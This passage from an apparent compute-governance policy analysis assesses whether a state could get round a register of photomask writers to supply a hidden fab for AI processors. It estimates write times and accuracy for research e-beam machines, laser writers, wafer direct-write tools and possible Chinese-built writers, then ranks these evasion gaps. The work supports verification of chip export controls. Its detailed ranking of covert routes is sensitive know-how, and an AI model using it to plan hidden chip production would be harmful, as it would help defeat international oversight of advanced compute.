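A state that avoided every registered mask writer would struggle to make the critical masks for an AI processor. Universities own many electron-beam machines that can draw on a mask, but these are slow and, more importantly, too inaccurate. Laser writers are fast but too coarse for the critical layers, and writing patterns directly onto wafers takes far too long for volume production. A new manufacturer of mask writers outside the register would be a much bigger problem. Such a company would most likely appear in China, although no Chinese company is publicly known to have delivered an electron-beam writer for advanced masks.

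### Single-spot research machines

Most research machines draw with a single small spot, as mask writers did in the 1990s. Some owners already use them for masks. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists photomasks among the uses of the university's machine, which takes standard six-inch plates. Not every research machine can hold such a plate. Tsinghua University asked its supplier for a machine that accepts samples at least 5 mm thick. A standard mask is 6.35 mm thick, so a machine could meet that specification without being able to hold one.

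The spot has to visit every point that needs exposure:

**write time = area × share exposed ÷ (grid spacing² × points per second)**

A pattern of 135 cm², about the size of the field in NuFlare's tests, would have about 40 trillion exposed points if 30% of its area were exposed on a grid of points 10 nm apart. Tsinghua asked for a scanning rate of at least 100 MHz, or 100 million points per second. At 100 MHz, each mask would take about 4.7 days. The Shanghai machine scans at 50 MHz and would need 9.4 days.

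A low beam current can slow the work further. At 100 MHz the spot stays on each point for 10 nanoseconds, so a resist that requires a dose of 100 µC/cm² needs a current of 10 nA. Both universities specify currents up to 100 nA, but a higher current widens the spot because the electrons repel each other. For its finest spot, 3 nm across, Tsinghua asked only for more than 1 nA. The table assumes that the machine runs continuously and leaves out the time spent moving the stage.

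| Setting | One mask | 25 critical masks | Full set of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz, 10 nA | 4.7 days | 4 months | 11 months |
| 50 MHz, 10 nA | 9.4 days | 8 months | 22 months |
| 100 MHz, 1 nA | 47 days | 3.2 years | 9 years |

A patient government could tolerate the speed in the first row. Five such machines working in parallel could write the 25 critical masks in less than a month, so speed alone doesn't rule out research machines.

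Accuracy is the harder limit. The deflectors can steer the beam across only a small square, so the machine writes the pattern one square at a time and moves the stage between squares. A 104 × 130 mm pattern needs about 54,000 squares if each is half a millimetre wide. Tsinghua asked for neighbouring squares to line up to within ±15 nm, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University gives ±12 nm for its machine. NuFlare reports a global position accuracy of 1.2 nm for the MBM-2000PLUS.

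These figures measure different things. Stitching error is the mismatch where two neighbouring squares meet, while global position accuracy is how far features anywhere on the plate lie from their intended places. A slightly but evenly stretched pattern could have perfect stitching and poor global accuracy, so dividing 15 by 1.2 does not show how much worse the research machine is. NuFlare's local position accuracy of 0.5 nm is probably closer to a stitching figure, and its engineers could not see the boundaries between strips on their map of local errors.

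A 15 nm mismatch would be far too large for a critical layer by any of these measures. The scanner would shrink it to 3.75 nm on the wafer, but the mask alone would still cause more error than ASML's best immersion scanners, which align layers to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. The seams would also cross the chip every 125 micrometres.

Long exposures make the problem worse. Tsinghua's specification allows the spot to drift by up to 30 nm an hour, and one mask takes more than 110 hours to expose. To keep the drift below 1 nm, the machine would have to check the spot's position every two minutes, or more than 3,000 times per mask.

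The specification is only the minimum that the supplier has to meet, and a skilled team could improve on it by writing the mask in several passes and shifting the squares each time, so that random errors partly cancel. But these errors shrink only with the square root of the number of passes, so cutting them from 15 nm to 1.5 nm would take 100 passes, or about 470 days per mask if the scanning rate stays the limit. Errors that repeat in every pass would remain. Research machines are therefore better suited to masks for older chips, such as the masks that JEOL's JBX-3050MV writes.

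### Adding research machines to the register

No public count of research machines is known, so this estimate is rough. MarketPublishers' *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market Growth 2026-2032* values the 2025 market at $1.717 billion, and the same seller put production at about 248 machines. If 20 were mask writers at $50 million each, the other 228 would average about $3.1 million. Fifteen years of production at 228 a year would total about 3,400 machines. If production instead grew by 9.6% a year to reach that level, the rate MarketPublishers forecasts for the market until 2032, the total would be about 1,900.

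Universities and institutes probably own only some of these machines. *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language review, cites an estimate that industry accounts for more than 91% of the market. If research institutions spent the other 9% on machines costing $3.1 million each, they would buy about 50 a year and would now own roughly 425 to 750. All these numbers depend on commercial market estimates of uncertain quality.

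A register of every single-spot machine could therefore have 2,000 to 3,500 entries, compared with 200 to 400 for mask writers. Most of the extra work would be spent on machines that cannot make a critical mask. A narrower rule could cover only single-spot machines that can hold a standard mask and stitch to within, say, 20 nm. If one in four qualified (an assumed share), the register would gain about 500 to 850 entries.

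These machines would be fairly easy to find. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, publishes the model, equipment number and location of its machine so that researchers can book it. Those researchers would also notice if secret work took up the machine for four months. Spare-parts records would help less. Tsinghua asked for ten sets of spare electron sources and apertures with its machine, and at 6,000 hours each, the sources would last almost seven years of continuous use.

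### Laser writers

Laser writers are faster, cheaper and easier to buy than electron-beam writers. Mycronic (2026) announced an order for one of its SLX laser writers at $5 million to $7 million, about a tenth of the price of an electron-beam writer. By December 2024 it had received more than 60 SLX orders in just over five years. Chinese companies also offer optical mask writers. In a 2026 draft filing for a Hong Kong listing, a Chinese maker of direct-writing equipment describes itself as one of three companies in the country with products for mask making.

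Laser writers are limited by their resolution. Tekscend Photomask (2025) separates laser-written masks for standard technology from electron-beam masks for the most advanced chips. The production plan of Guanshi, the mask maker in Ningbo, gives more detail on this division. The last three rows of the table are phase-shift masks, which have a film that shifts the light waves to sharpen the printed image.

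| Type of mask | Chip generations | Planned masks per year | Average price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, laser-written | 350 to 130 nm | 5,100 | 6,200 |
| Chrome, electron-beam | 180 to 65 nm | 2,200 | 16,000 |
| Phase-shift, for 248 nm light | 130 to 55 nm | 2,500 | 72,800 |
| Phase-shift, for 193 nm light | 110 to 28 nm | 1,650 | 210,000 |
| Phase-shift, for 193 nm immersion scanners | 55 to 28 nm | 1,000 | 260,000 |

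Laser-written chrome masks make up 41% of one company's planned output but less than 4% of its planned revenue. The plan reflects expected sales, so it doesn't establish a physical limit on what lasers can write. An advanced chip also has coarse upper layers, and lasers can write many of the masks for those layers.

Mycronic says its newer SLX e2 laser writers have finer resolution and can replace electron-beam writers for a larger share of masks for older chips. At a 2025 conference, Mycronic and the mask maker DNP presented a comparison of masks from a laser writer and a variable-shaped-beam writer. They used a microscope that imitates a scanner's optics to predict what each mask would print, and concluded that the results were very similar, according to Semiconductor Engineering (2025). The article's author had found the same in a study more than 20 years earlier, for patterns that the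 laser could resolve.

That condition matters most for a hidden fab, but the article gives no feature sizes. *Evaluating high-throughput mask systems* (Glimtoft, Eklund and colleagues, 2024), a Mycronic study probably from the same project, compares the two kinds of mask for what it calls mainstream technology. Neither source claims that a laser can write the critical masks for a 7 nm-class chip.

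Laser writers come closer to being able to make DUV masks than EUV masks. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* notes that immersion scanners print features down to 38 nm in one exposure, which corresponds to 152 nm on the mask. The Hong Kong draft's industry chapter gives 100 nm as the lower end of the main range for optical direct writing. But the helper shapes on a DUV mask are smaller than its main features, and the edges of the main features need far finer control than their width suggests. A fab could leave out the smallest helper shapes and accept more faulty chips, but nobody is publicly known to have made a 7 nm-class chip this way.

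Intel has qualified a Mycronic laser writer for both its optical and EUV mask processes. On the EUV masks, the laser may draw only coarser features, such as a wide dark border, and not the circuit patterns.

### Writing straight onto wafers

An electron beam can draw a circuit directly on a wafer without a mask, so a register of mask writers would not detect chips made this way. Direct writing is difficult because the beam has to cover far more area. A mask is written once and then used for thousands of wafers, while a direct-writing machine has to draw every layer of every wafer.

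A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². A single-spot machine would need about 25 days to write one layer on it, by the earlier formula and again assuming that 30% of the area is exposed on a 10 nm grid at 100 MHz. An immersion scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour takes 13 seconds. The electron beam would actually need even longer than 25 days, because patterns on the wafer are a quarter of the size of those on the mask and would need a finer grid.

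The American company Multibeam makes a faster machine, the MBX, with about 18 small electron-beam columns that write on the wafer at the same time. LaPedus reports that the MBX has a resolution of 30 nm or better and is ten times as productive as a single beam. At that speed, a layer would take about two and a half days. If a hidden fab used the MBX only for the 25 critical layers and printed the rest with laser-written masks, each wafer would still take 61 days. One MBX could therefore finish about six wafers a year, or 300 processors at the earlier figure of 50 per wafer. A fab making 10,000 wafers a year would need about 1,700 machines. Multibeam aims the MBX at specialised products such as photonics and advanced packaging, not at leading-edge processors.

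Direct writing could still help a hidden programme in a small way. Engineers could use it to test parts of a design before ordering masks, and would then need fewer corrected masks.

A large increase in the number of beams could change this conclusion. Guo and colleagues discuss a design with about a million beams and a throughput of up to 100 wafers an hour, as a research direction mainly for mask writing. If someone built a working version for wafers, governments would have to track it as closely as a scanner.

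### The Chinese machines known so far

In August 2025 the Hangzhou government announced Xizhi, which it called China's first commercial electron-beam lithography machine. According to TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025), the machine writes directly on silicon, draws 8 nm lines and has a precision of 0.6 nm. Its developers intend it for research on quantum chips and other new semiconductors. They had tested it at a customer's site, and several research institutes were discussing purchases.

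Xizhi is a research machine for wafers, and the announcement doesn't present it as a mask writer. Its 0.6 nm figure may not mean that it is more accurate than NuFlare's machine, at 1.2 nm, because the announcement doesn't define "precision". The figure could describe a small step size or a beam that stays steady over a short distance, and neither would be good evidence of accuracy across a six-inch plate. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, advises caution about such announcements in general, because local governments and companies in China compete for Beijing's attention and money. It also calls the machine a real step forward for Chinese research institutes that export controls had cut off from foreign equipment.

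The broadest account of the Chinese makers is a review by Guo and colleagues. Chinese work on electron-beam lithography had largely stopped by the early 2000s and resumed only in the past decade. The review names several organisations now developing machines or components, including the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, where its main authors work, and the 48th Research Institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC. Its main commercial example is the Pharos 310, a machine from the Beijing company Jinjing Technology that draws features smaller than 15 nm and already has several users. The review names only IMS and NuFlare as the leading makers of shaped-beam and multi-beam machines, and describes no Chinese product of either type.

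Two other sources support this. Guanshi told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in 2026 that all the key equipment for its mask shop was imported and that a few foreign companies controlled most of the supply. Guanshi began buying the equipment in 2023, so its statement is better evidence for that year than for 2026. Tom's Hardware's 2026 survey of Chinese chip-making tools covers scanners, etching, deposition and measurement but mentions no mask writer.

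Patents are weak evidence of a working mask writer, because an inventor can patent a design without building it. Mask-making patents also cover many other parts of the process. Guanshi's mask subsidiary had eight patents and applications at the end of 2025, for inventions such as a tool that removes pellicles, but none was for a mask writer. A named buyer, a passed acceptance test, or a fab that had printed chips with masks from the machine would be better evidence of a Chinese mask writer.

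The lack of such evidence is only moderately reassuring. Guo and colleagues write that several Chinese groups are working on electron-beam lithography without publicizing it. A state that wanted a secret source of masks would have good reason not to announce its first successful machine.

### What a domestic writer would do to the register

A Chinese mask writer would not need to be as fast as NuFlare's or IMS's machines to supply a hidden fab. Even at 110 good masks a year, the worst case in the earlier table, it would finish a 70-mask set in under eight months. Its designers could focus on accuracy and accept a machine too slow to succeed commercially.

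The effect on the register would depend on whether the new maker reported its deliveries. If China had joined the agreement, its maker could file the same lists as the other three. But comparing those lists with owners' declarations would still miss a machine left out of both. For a Japanese mask writer in China, inspectors could still check export licences and customs records, but a machine made and used in China would have neither.

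Domestic service would remove the other main source of evidence. Local engineers would repair the writer with local parts, so no foreign maker would see its serial number, receive its worn blanking array or notice an order from an unlisted address. Foreign governments could also no longer cut off service. China is already seeking similar independence for scanners. According to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), Chinese-made immersion scanners would give the country's chipmakers an alternative if Western governments further restricted exports or servicing.

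Imported components could provide some evidence for a while. Japanese suppliers still provide many critical parts for China's new immersion scanners, and Tom's Hardware reports that delays in supplying them have limited production. Guo and colleagues describe a similar dependence in electron-beam lithography, where Chinese makers still need better electron sources, laser position sensors and vacuum pumps. Owners of machines with imported parts also often rely on foreign technicians for maintenance. Inspectors could ask suppliers of the most specialised parts to report their sales, though sales of ordinary pumps would reveal little.

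This evidence may not last. *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese scanner maker, claims more than 90% of the key components in its chip-making scanners are now domestic. But the most advanced scanner SMEE was known to be shipping earlier that year was a dry machine for 90 nm chips, and a mask writer needs different and in some respects more precise parts.

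The history of Chinese scanners gives a rough idea of the time available before China could build its own mask writer. Yuliangsheng, a start-up founded in 2022, had an immersion scanner under test by 2025, and the state-owned company that absorbed its team began low-volume production in 2026. A mask-writer programme on the same schedule would take about four years. It could take longer because far fewer Chinese engineers have worked on mask writers, but a programme could also already be under way.

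### Ranking the gaps

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each gap weakens tracking at the end of 2026. It includes masks made before an agreement, covert use of registered writers and unexplained older machines, because a state would weigh those options against the ones in this section.

| Rank | Gap | Available now? | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Masks made before an agreement | Yes | They can have full accuracy, and later monitoring of writers cannot reveal them |
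| 2 | Covert use of registered writers | Yes | The masks are equally good, but the owner has to falsify a record for each one |
| 3 | Unexplained older machines | Possibly | One could be enough, but most are too old for 7 nm-class masks |
| 4 | Chinese-built mask writers | None publicly known | They could supply new designs for years without foreign delivery or service records |
| 5 | Single-spot research machines | For coarser masks | They are numerous and unregistered, but too inaccurate for critical layers |
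| 6 | Laser writers | For coarser layers | They cannot finish an advanced mask set alone |
| 7 | Direct writing on wafers | For prototypes | One machine could make only a few hundred processors a year |

Chinese-built writers are the hardest to rank. They are fourth only because no delivered machine is publicly known. A confirmed delivery of one accurate enough for 7 nm-class masks would move them to first. This is because stored masks wear out and their designs become outdated, while a state with its own writer and engineers could keep making new masks.

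Research machines rank above laser writers because their spot is already fine enough to write critical patterns. Better stages and calibration could reduce their placement errors, and a state could tolerate waiting months for a mask. A laser writer is more useful to a fab that already has a hidden electron-beam writer, since it can make the masks for the coarse layers.
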